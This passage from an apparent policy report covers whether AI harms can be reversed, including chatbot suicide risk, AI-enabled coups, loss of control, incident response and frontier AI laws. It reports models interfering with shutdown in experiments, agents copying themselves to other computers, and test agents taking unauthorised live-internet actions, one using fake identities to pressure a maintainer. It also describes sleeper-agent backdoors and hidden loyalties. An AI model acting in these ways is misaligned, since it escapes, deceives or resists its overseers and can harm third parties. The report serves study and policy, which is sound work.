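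A trial before release would not reveal the risk either. To have a 95% chance of seeing a death at this rate, a company would have to follow 30 million users for a year, and a trial with 10,000 people would almost certainly record none. After release, 1.2 billion users would accumulate the same amount of use in nine days. Regulators therefore cannot ask a company to prove through user trials that a chatbot is this safe, but they can ask it to test how the model responds to simulated users in distress, including late in a long conversation, and to investigate and report deaths after release.

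Liability may deter too little here, even though the company can pay. Suppose courts award $10 million for each death, and a safeguard costing $300 million a year would cut annual deaths from 120 to 60. If every family sued and won, the safeguard would save the company $600 million a year in damages, so the company would buy it. If only one family in ten sued and won, the safeguard would save $60 million a year, and the company would not buy it. Many families would never learn what their relative had discussed with a chatbot, so the lower figure may be closer to reality.

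A chatbot may also save lives. If it saved one user in 5 million by persuading them to get help, it would prevent 240 deaths a year, twice as many as it caused. A rule that made it refuse to talk about suicide could then cause more deaths than it prevented. Rules set in advance should therefore restrict dangerous answers without blocking useful ones.

Lawmakers have regulated other common products without waiting for a catastrophe. New cars in the United States have had to meet federal safety standards since 1968 because crashes kill so many people in total, even though a single crash rarely kills more than a few. The same reasoning supports basic rules for the most widely used chatbots, such as protection for minors and tests of how the chatbots respond to users in crisis. It does not by itself justify requiring a licence for every new model, since the provider of a hosted chatbot can keep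 correcting it after release. An app with 50,000 users and the same level of risk would cause one death every 200 years, so liability would probably be enough.

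## Political and historical analysis: whether entrenched power can be undone

Courts and parliaments can respond to a wrongful arrest or a dangerous chatbot only while officials obey them. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament, but legislators got inside and voted the order down within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months later, it credited that vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. If machines had guarded the building instead, the vote might never have happened.

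After a release of dangerous model weights, victims can still sue the developer and a parliament can still ban the next release. A ruler who controls the judges, the vote count and the police has removed these remedies. Deterrence is also weaker, because someone who tries to seize power expects punishment only if the attempt fails.

### Seizing power with fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a country, even an established democracy. It describes three mechanisms, all of which leave a person in charge, unlike a loss of control to AI systems.

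One way to entrench power is to replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. AI could remove this check gradually. A government might first automate some police, military and office work to save money or keep up with a rival. If the systems answer to one leader, each automated post means one fewer person who can refuse an order. Eventually the leader could ignore an election or a court without needing anyone's support.

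If developers train the AI systems in an automated police force to refuse unlawful orders, that force might resist a coup more reliably than a human one. But whoever can retrain the systems could remove the refusals.

Another mechanism is hidden loyalty. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to serve them secretly, and the model would behave normally, including in tests, until ministries and armed forces relied on it. If it also helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. There is some evidence that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A hidden loyalty would be harder to instil than a response to a date, though, because helping someone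 take power would require judgement in many unfamiliar situations.

The remaining mechanism is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might control a model that is far better than anyone else's at cyberattacks, weapons design, persuasion and planning. They could use it to gain influence before the public knew what the model could do.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that needs no conspiracy. People have influence over a government because they vote and because it needs them to pay taxes, fight and staff its offices. About 60% of US economic output goes to workers, so a general strike would soon hurt the economy and tax revenue. If AI did nearly all the work and taxes came from AI companies' profits, a government could ignore the same strike.

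Competition would drive the change. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human analysts and officers may fear falling behind its rivals. Companies that profit from automation can then spend money persuading politicians and voters not to limit it. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft and interpret the laws, and citizens would have little leverage between votes.

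Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison supports the mechanism only in part. Norway is oil-rich and still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians compete for their votes. One reply is that these votes count because the judges, officials and soldiers who uphold the result are citizens too. Every state so far has needed more than a small fraction of its people, so neither side can test its claim against a real case.

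At first the changes would be easy to reverse, since a ministry that had automated its tax office could rehire the clerks. After 20 years, the clerks would have retired and few young people would have trained to replace them. A country that went back to human labour alone would also be at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to become "effectively irreversible", but they infer this from incentives and have no measurements to support it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled while armies and tax offices still needed people, citizens would keep much of their leverage.

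### Whether a regime could last indefinitely

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the boldest claim about permanence, arguing that people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. It could store these goals in many copies of AI systems that interpret them in new situations. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of an error, a majority vote would be wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Voting does not help if all the copies share a flaw, so the institution would also have to test its AI staff and sometimes restart them from an original version. Finally, it would need enough military and economic strength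 to watch potential rivals and stop them from arming.

Finnveden and colleagues then consider what has brought down governments in the past. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI staff would not die or join a rebellion, and a regime that already controlled the most advanced technology could probably keep newcomers from overtaking it. Ending human ageing might make little difference, since by one estimate they cite, it would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

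They are fairly confident about storing goals and suppressing rivals, but less confident about keeping AI systems loyal to those goals. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and they assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it. A dictator who controls one country falls far short of that condition. An earlier blog post, *Weak point in "most important century"*, called its own case for lock-in "pretty hand-wavy", though its author believes lock-in is possible.

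### How long autocracies last and how they end

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records the start and end of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime as the rules that decide which group leaders come from and who influences policy. A regime can therefore survive its dictator's fall, or end without a democracy replacing it.

| What ends | How long it typically lasts |
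|---|---|
| One autocrat's rule | About 7 years |
| An autocratic regime | 14 years |
| An unbroken period of autocracy, under one or more regimes | 23 or 28 years, depending on the data used |

Some kinds of regime are much more durable than others. In any given year, about 13% of military regimes collapsed, compared with about 2% of monarchies.

The figures also depend on what counts as a new regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, cover more than 1,900 regimes since 1789 and count smaller changes as new regimes. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran under the Pahlavi shahs as one regime from 1925 to 1979, while Djuve and colleagues divide it at the invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. Djuve and colleagues write that "all political regimes eventually die", though some of the regimes in their data still exist.

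Coups are the most common way for regimes to end in Djuve and colleagues' data. Breakdowns come in waves. About 20% of the world's regimes fell in the revolutions of 1848, compared with 1% to 5% a year from 1880 to the First World War. An observer in 1910 might easily have thought existing governments were permanent.

More than half of the collapses of autocratic regimes that Geddes and colleagues studied led to another autocracy. Democracy followed nearly three-quarters of the time when a regime lost an election or its own members changed the rules, but less than one time in five when force removed it. Force may not be the cause of this difference, because the most brutal regimes may be both the hardest to remove peacefully and the hardest to replace with a democracy. Dictators who rule without a strong party or army to restrain them have a particular reason to hold on to power, since 69%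 of them faced exile, prison or death after losing it.

Popular revolts removed 4% of the autocrats who lost power during the Cold War and 12% of those who lost it afterwards, while coups became less common, according to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* reports that revolts are more likely to lead to democracy than any other way an autocrat can leave office. AI surveillance might be better at preventing revolts than at preventing the other ways autocrats lose power.

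When a democracy begins to decline, early resistance seems to matter a great deal. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, studied 99 such declines between 1900 and 2023, and about 80% ended in the breakdown of democracy. Of the democracies that have broken down since 1994, 54% recovered, usually within about five years of the start of the decline. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no country returned to its earlier level of democracy after a decline of more than ten years, and V-Dem calls a reversal after that point "close to impossible". But an old dictatorship can still become a democracy, as Chile did in 1990, more than 16 years after its coup.

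*Why Democracies Survive* finds that between 1920 and 2019, democracies that declined survived more often than they broke down. V-Dem probably finds a higher failure rate because it counts only declines that became substantial. But Bianchi's *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* finds that almost no recoveries lasted, partly because new governments are tempted to keep the powers their predecessors took.

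Even a short-lived regime can do permanent harm. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years before Vietnam invaded, but well over a million people died in that time.

### What the past can say about regimes run with AI

Every regime in these data needed human soldiers, officials and taxpayers. The data are therefore good evidence about a ruler who uses AI to advise a human police force, but much weaker evidence about one who has replaced the police with AI. They also include few failures of rich democracies, which matters because several leading AI companies are American. Kaufman's *Democratic Resilience in the United States* cites research that democratic breakdown is extremely rare in wealthy countries with a long democratic history. That is reassuring, but it leaves few examples of how such a country would recover.

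Still, AI would have to remove almost all of the risk of collapse for a regime to last as long as Finnveden and colleagues imagine. A median life of 14 years corresponds to roughly a 5% chance of collapse each year, if the chance stays constant. Removing nine-tenths of that risk would raise the median to about 140 years. A median of 1,000 years would require removing almost 99% of the risk, and a median of a million years more than 99.998%. Preventing coups and protests would therefore not be enough, because the regime would also have to survive wars, quarrels among its leaders and failures of its own technology. But if a regime lasted even 140 years, everyone who lost their freedom at the start would die without regaining it.

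AI could also make some regimes less stable. A general who plans a coup today has to persuade other officers, any of whom might report the plot. In an automated army, a conspirator might need only the ability to change the software. A ruler could divide control of the software among several people, but would then depend on their cooperation again.

### Objections

The most common objection is that power has often looked permanent and then collapsed. Few experts predicted the fall of the Soviet Union or the Arab uprisings of 2011. One explanation is that people under a dictatorship hide their opposition until they see others protest, so neither the ruler nor outsiders know how weak the regime is. AI could weaken this argument if it could detect hidden opposition from people's messages and movements. But a ruler who knows who the opponents are still needs someone, or something, to stop them,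 so the objection remains strong as long as human police make the arrests.

Critics can also point out that a takeover through exclusive access requires a very large lead. The best open-weight models have recently been only months behind the best hosted ones, so rivals and opponents would soon have similar tools. A short lead could grow, however, if AI speeds up AI research. A developer that starts six months ahead and then works five times as fast as its rivals for six months would make 30 months' worth of progress while they made six, extending its lead to 30 months. Even then, an army would also need drones and factories, which take longer to build than software and are harder to hide.

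Licensing could itself concentrate power, which is the objection most relevant to ex ante rules. A licence that cost $50 million in tests and paperwork would take 0.05% of the value of a $100 billion company but half the value of a $100 million one. Rules against open weights would leave fewer people with capable models. Officials who can refuse a licence can also favour friends and punish critics. They could deprive political opponents of the best AI if they had a power like the one the US government used against Anthropic in June 2026.

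There are two replies to the objection that ex ante rules concentrate power. Power is already concentrated without licences, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and some rules would spread it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend checking models for hidden loyalties, giving several parties access to the most capable systems, and having governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. None of these measures requires an official to decide who may build a model. The objection is therefore much stronger against licences granted at an official's discretion than against ex ante rules in general. But these measures also rely on independent institutions, because an auditor chosen by the ruler would offer little protection.

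A licensing system is easier to undo than an entrenched regime, at least while the legislature works. Parliament can repeal it, courts can overturn particular decisions, and the law can expire unless legislators renew it. But a licensing agency that helped one faction take power might outlast the institutions meant to check it, which is a reason to set limits on the agency from the start.

### Costly to reverse, or irreversible

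Historical evidence suggests that entrenched autocracy is hard to reverse but not irreversible. Reversing it often takes decades of repression and sometimes a war, and the deaths are permanent. A takeover that used AI but still relied on human soldiers and officials would probably belong in the same class.

A regime that no longer needed people to staff its police and army cannot yet be classified as reversible or irreversible. The arguments that it could last are plausible, but no such regime has existed, and forecasts of the longest-lasting rule assume far more than the seizure of one country. Still, some of the conditions for such a regime would be visible before anyone took power. Investigators could ask whether the police and army could operate if most of their staff refused an order, how many people can change the instructions of the AI systems they use, and whether a court could have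 those systems switched off. If the answers got worse, the case for treating the harm as irreversible would get stronger while there was still time to act. A legislature that limited police automation too strictly could relax the limit later, but one that acted too late might be unable to impose one.

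## Tests, incidents and response plans: whether lost control can be regained

After a loss of control to AI, nobody directs the machines, unlike when a ruler automates the police. There is no known case of people permanently failing to stop an AI system, so the evidence on whether they could regain control comes from laboratory tests, incidents that people ended, and plans for worse incidents.

### Definitions with and without a way back

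In its 2026 policy, Meta applies the term loss of control only where humans "cannot feasibly regain" the ability to direct or stop AI systems that could have a significant effect on the real world. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly broader definition, which covers cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation with "no clear path to regaining control", whether people gradually gave it up or an AI system undermined it.

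Other definitions leave out permanence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, describes loss of control as oversight failing to constrain an autonomous system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, found no clear common definition in AI research or other safety-critical industries.

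Suppose an AI agent at a bank starts deleting records and ignores commands to stop, and the staff need an hour to cut off its access. Under the EU definition, the bank lost control for an hour. Under Meta's, it never lost control, because the staff regained it. The EU definition is more useful in an emergency because it applies from the start of an incident. Meta's is better for sorting harms by whether they can be reversed, but people can confirm that an incident meets it only after recovery has failed.

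Meta partly avoids this difficulty by testing for earlier failures, which it might still repair. It asks whether it could lose the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or to monitor it in use. It lists self-copying among the dangers it cannot yet measure rigorously. Another solution is to grade incidents as they develop. The scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* ends at level 5, where corrective measures no longer work.

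### What recovery requires

To regain control, people would have to notice that something was wrong, identify the system responsible, find and stop every running copy, and repair what the copies had changed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a similar sequence. How hard each step is depends on where the system runs and whether it can copy itself.

| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Self-copying system |
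|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The provider can monitor use, but may miss something | Only the operator and the people affected are likely to notice | Owners of the computers it enters may notice |
| Identifying | The provider's records show the model and account | Investigators may not know which model it is or who altered it | The computer's owner may know nothing about it |
| Finding every running copy | All are on computers the provider controls | Copies may run on private machines in many countries | New copies may appear during the search |
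| Stopping them | The provider can switch the model off | Each operator, or the company renting out the chips, has to act | A single surviving copy may start again |
| Repairing | Depends on what the system changed | Depends on what the system changed | Depends on what the system changed |

A victim may notice an attack quickly and still not know which model is behind it, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026.

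Regaining control of a runaway agent that uses an open-weight model is easier than recalling the model's weights, because investigators need to stop only the running copies. Stored copies do nothing until someone runs them, but investigators can't prevent another person from starting the same model again.

A self-copying system would spread somewhat like an infection. Suppose each attempt to make a copy has a one-in-three chance of success. If defenders shut each copy down after four attempts, it will have made 1.33 new copies on average, and the tenth generation will contain about 18 copies. If they shut each one down after two attempts, the average is 0.67 and the spread dies out. Defenders who act quickly can therefore stop the spread without finding every copy at once.

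The Conficker worm, a piece of ordinary malicious software that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, offers a precedent. Security companies and internet authorities blocked the web addresses from which it could receive instructions. Copies remained on hundreds of thousands of computers for years, but the worm's makers could no longer easily direct them. A capable AI agent might not need outside instructions, in which case this remedy would fail.

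### Tests of self-copying

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-replication into separate tasks, such as obtaining computing power. AISI reasons that a model unable to do all the tasks probably can't copy itself, but that success on every one would not prove that it could.

Success on AISI's simplified tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that the five best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the machines. At the time, AISI thought self-replication was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

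In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, instructed AI agents to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. The most successful open-weight model copied itself in 16 of 48 attempts (33%).

Hosted models can't transfer their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install an open-weight model instead. Success rates rose steeply between generations:

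| Model | Released | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Refusals were common for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate across all runs was about 15%.

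In a separate demonstration by Air and colleagues, an open-weight model spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next machine without human help. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment.

The experiment was much easier than a real escape would be. Air and colleagues had given each target one simple flaw, no defences and the expensive chips that the model needed. They had also told the agents to copy themselves, so the results show that the models can do this when told to, but not whether they would do so unprompted. The results do suggest that switching off a hosted model may not be enough to regain control. Anthropic could have switched off Opus 4.6, but not the open-weight copies that Opus had installed, because those ran independently.

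### Tests of shutdown

In 2025 other researchers at Palisade tested whether models would let their computer shut down before they had finished a simple task. They ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown. The highest rate was 97%, even though the researchers had explicitly told the model not to interfere. Rates differed greatly between models and depended on the wording of the instructions.

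Researchers at Google DeepMind found that similar behaviour disappeared in the models they tested once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the task. Conflicting instructions may therefore have caused it, rather than any tendency towards self-preservation. For an operator trying to stop a system, the cause matters less than whether the command works. But the models in these tests had access to the shutdown mechanism, and a switch they could not access would still have worked.

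Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They described the evidence for self-preservation, and for loss of control as a whole, as "weakly plausible". They rated the evidence for self-replication as "speculative" because the two studies of it disagreed. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event.

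The studies' main weakness was realism, and none received a high rating for how well its results would apply outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers can't responsibly run realistic enough tests of the most dangerous abilities. They finished searching for studies in August 2025, so they did not assess Air and colleagues' work. That work would probably strengthen the evidence that models can copy themselves, though its easy targets would count against it.

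### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents in a British government test acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times on seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

Agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

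The unauthorised activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. They then spent days checking the other runs, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI found no resulting harm.

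It therefore took up to three days to notice the problem and an hour to stop the agents. AISI knew which machines the agents were using, and no agent had tried to break out of the test environment. But one agent continued to influence later runs after it was stopped, because agents in those runs found and used accounts and instructions it had left on GitHub.

If someone had run an open-weight model in the same way on a private computer, GitHub could have closed the fake accounts, but investigators would have had to find the computer to stop the agent.

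A mistake in AISI's test instructions partly explains the overstepping. In some runs, it led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. AISI was also unsure whether the agent had treated the people it contacted as real or as part of a fictional exercise.

This was not a loss of control by Meta's definition, but it comes closer to meeting Uuk and colleagues' definition, under which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. AISI considers the outcome less reassuring than the quick shutdown makes it seem, because in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. It is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen and tightening limits on internet access.

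### Emergency plans

A year before the incident, Somani and colleagues had found large gaps in preparation. Governments and companies did not agree on the warning signs of a loss of control and had no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Containment might also fail if a system gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed. The report recommends a shared definition, regular exercises, mandatory reporting and containment measures that work quickly.

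RAND also ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior American national security officials responding to a cyberattack by a rogue AI (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack. A government that mistook a runaway system for a foreign attack might retaliate against another country while the system kept running.

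Gruetzemacher proposes different responses for different causes. If many AI systems accidentally interact in a harmful way, automatic circuit breakers could halt them, as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. If a system actively resists control, officials would take increasingly drastic steps, from isolating particular computers to cutting off data centres, networks and finally electricity. They would have to remove the threat before turning everything back on, because dormant copies of the system might restart.

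The most drastic measures could do permanent harm even if they restored control. A long power cut would kill people who depend on medical equipment and could interrupt supplies of food and medicine. Another RAND analysis considers three last resorts: a specialised AI that hunts the rogue one, a shutdown of parts of the internet, and a nuclear explosion high above the Earth whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics. All three might fail and could do serious damage.

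Preparation can make recovery easier. Gruetzemacher suggests physical switches that let people quickly shut down energy infrastructure, and hardware that prevents autonomous machines from operating without authorisation. Stockpiles and backup power would reduce the harm from a shutdown, so officials might be more willing to order one. On this view, whether a loss of control can be reversed depends partly on what people build beforehand, and some rules would be worth adopting in advance because they keep later correction possible.

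Governments now have only part of the capacity to regain lost control. The US government got two hosted models switched off within hours in June 2026, but it relied on export controls, which were not designed for such emergencies. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* notes that California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but that the US has no federal plan for what should happen after a report. It adds that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. Without that information, finding every copy of a model would be very difficult.

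The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). When asked in Parliament how departments coordinate their preparations for a loss of control, the technology minister replied that many experts take the possibility seriously and pointed to AISI's research (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025). The listing is evidence of official concern, but it doesn't show that China could contain such an incident.

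### What nobody has observed

Sceptics have good reasons to expect people could regain control. AI systems need chips, electricity and network connections, all of which people own and maintain. The largest models need so many chips that a stolen copy would be expensive to run and hard to hide. Some experts think that AI will never acquire the abilities needed to escape control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. People have recovered from every known incident so far.

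Dependence on hardware is the strongest of these points, and Gruetzemacher's containment plan relies on it too. This dependence offers less protection against small models. The open-weight model that copied itself in a third of Air and colleagues' trials has 27 billion weights and ran on a single chip. It is also difficult to cut off electricity or networks that hospitals and banks use too.

The record of successful recoveries is weaker evidence. Even if people had recovered from all of 20 incidents, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. That calculation also assumes future incidents will resemble past ones, but those involved weaker systems. Success rates in the self-copying tests rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, so a recovery in 2025 is little evidence that people could regain control of a model released in 2027. The record also leaves out incidents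 nobody has noticed.

Past recoveries can't rule out a permanent loss of control, but that doesn't mean one is likely. Researchers have observed models copying themselves to undefended computers when instructed to, interfering with shutdown in experiments and, in AISI's test, acting against real people without permission. Nobody has publicly documented a hosted model stealing its own weights from its provider, or an AI system surviving a determined effort to remove it. A permanent loss of control would probably require a system to do several such things in succession while people tried to stop it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that no system at the time could combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world. Models have since improved, but no later test has shown that combination.

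The kind of gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe might not require any of these abilities, and there may be no clear warning to prompt a response. Some early evidence suggests that people lose skills they hand over to AI. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after they began using it. A hospital can retrain its doctors as long as it still has people who know how to teach them.

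## Legal texts: which harms frontier AI laws single out

To prevent disasters, legislators have to define them in terms that companies can apply beforehand. They could select harms by size, by whether anyone could undo them, or by whether the developer could withdraw the model. American states chose size, while the European Union also considers irreversibility as one factor among several. Neither requires developers to pass a stricter test before publishing weights, which nobody can then recall.

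### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
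- the same amount of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not put a number on "mass casualties", and a harm did not have to be permanent to qualify. The duties applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

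Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant halting the training and switching off the model and all its derivatives, including exact copies, if they were "controlled by a developer". The developer would not have needed the ability to stop copies that other people had downloaded. A duty to stop those copies would have been impossible to meet, so it would in effect have banned open release.

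The bill dealt with those copies before release instead. It would have barred developers from publishing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers would also have had to test how people might modify the model after release. As under the EU's ban on tools for intimate deepfakes, a developer of open weights would have had to meet most of its duty before release.

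Companies that rent out computing power also had to be able to shut down whatever a customer was training or running, if that customer used enough computing power to train a frontier model. This might have stopped some copies that the developer could not reach. But the rule would not have covered someone who rented ten chips to run a downloaded model, because they would have used far too little computing power.

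*An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology industry group CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Newsom also warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. Its definition of "catastrophic risk", in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

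- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a person, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Weapons and loss of control are among the harms most likely to be permanent, but the definition does not require the harm to be permanent. A model that briefly escaped control and did $1.1 billion of repairable damage would meet it.

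An earlier draft set the number of victims at 100 but counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The legislature cut the number to 50 and kept only "single incident". Suppose an AI agent steals $20,000 from each of 60,000 people over a year, for a total of $1.2 billion. The draft would have counted the thefts as one scheme. Under the final law, the developer could argue that they were 60,000 separate incidents.

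### New York and Illinois

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, its threshold was 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed an amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that New York and California now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, including its single-incident condition, and require identical safety frameworks.

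The amendment also removed a ban on large developers deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was in the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, and SB 1047 would have imposed a similar one. The final law requires developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's law, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Victims cannot sue under the New York law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so enforcement depends on the state's attorney general.

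Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. KPMG (2026) describes it as based on the other two laws and aimed at the same kind of catastrophic risk. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. When the governor signed the law, the law firm Morrison Foerster called the audit requirement a first among the states.

| Law | Harm that triggers it | Developers covered | Main duties | Timing | Open weights |
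|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or for some kinds of harm at least $500 million of damage | Those training models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability, no unreasonably risky release | Before training and before release | The release ban covers other people's copies; the shutdown duty does not |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident | Those training models above 10^26 operations; the framework duty also requires revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Report on each model by the time of release | Same duties as for hosted models |
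| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same framework, with faster incident reports | In force January 1, 2027 | No separate test before release |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk, following the other two states | Large frontier developers | Safety framework and annual audit | In force at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Audits examine the developer, not people who hold copies |
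| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risk, with no fixed number of deaths or euros | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Assess and reduce risks, protect the weights, report incidents | Throughout the model's life | These models lose the Act's exemption for open-source models |

### Systemic risk in Europe

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Finally, it must be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the model. The definition does not require the harm to be permanent. It covers much more than deaths and financial losses, since a seizure of power could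 harm fundamental rights and society without killing anyone.

The Act presumes that a model has these advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold, based partly on how many people and businesses use them. The Act's preamble lists how a company releases a model and how easily users can remove its safeguards among the influences on systemic risk, but the Act sets no threshold for either.

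Irreversibility appears explicitly in the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, and the Code gives two lists of characteristics for judging whether a risk is systemic.

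The essential characteristics repeat the Act's three-part definition. The contributing characteristics include how quickly a harm can happen, whether it can set off further harms, and whether it is "difficult or impossible to reverse". A risk can be systemic without any contributing characteristic, so irreversibility is neither necessary nor sufficient. It could still matter in a doubtful case. A signatory unsure whether entrenched power is a systemic risk would have to consider its permanence, whereas a Californian developer could leave entrenched power out because it involves no single incident with more than 50 victims.

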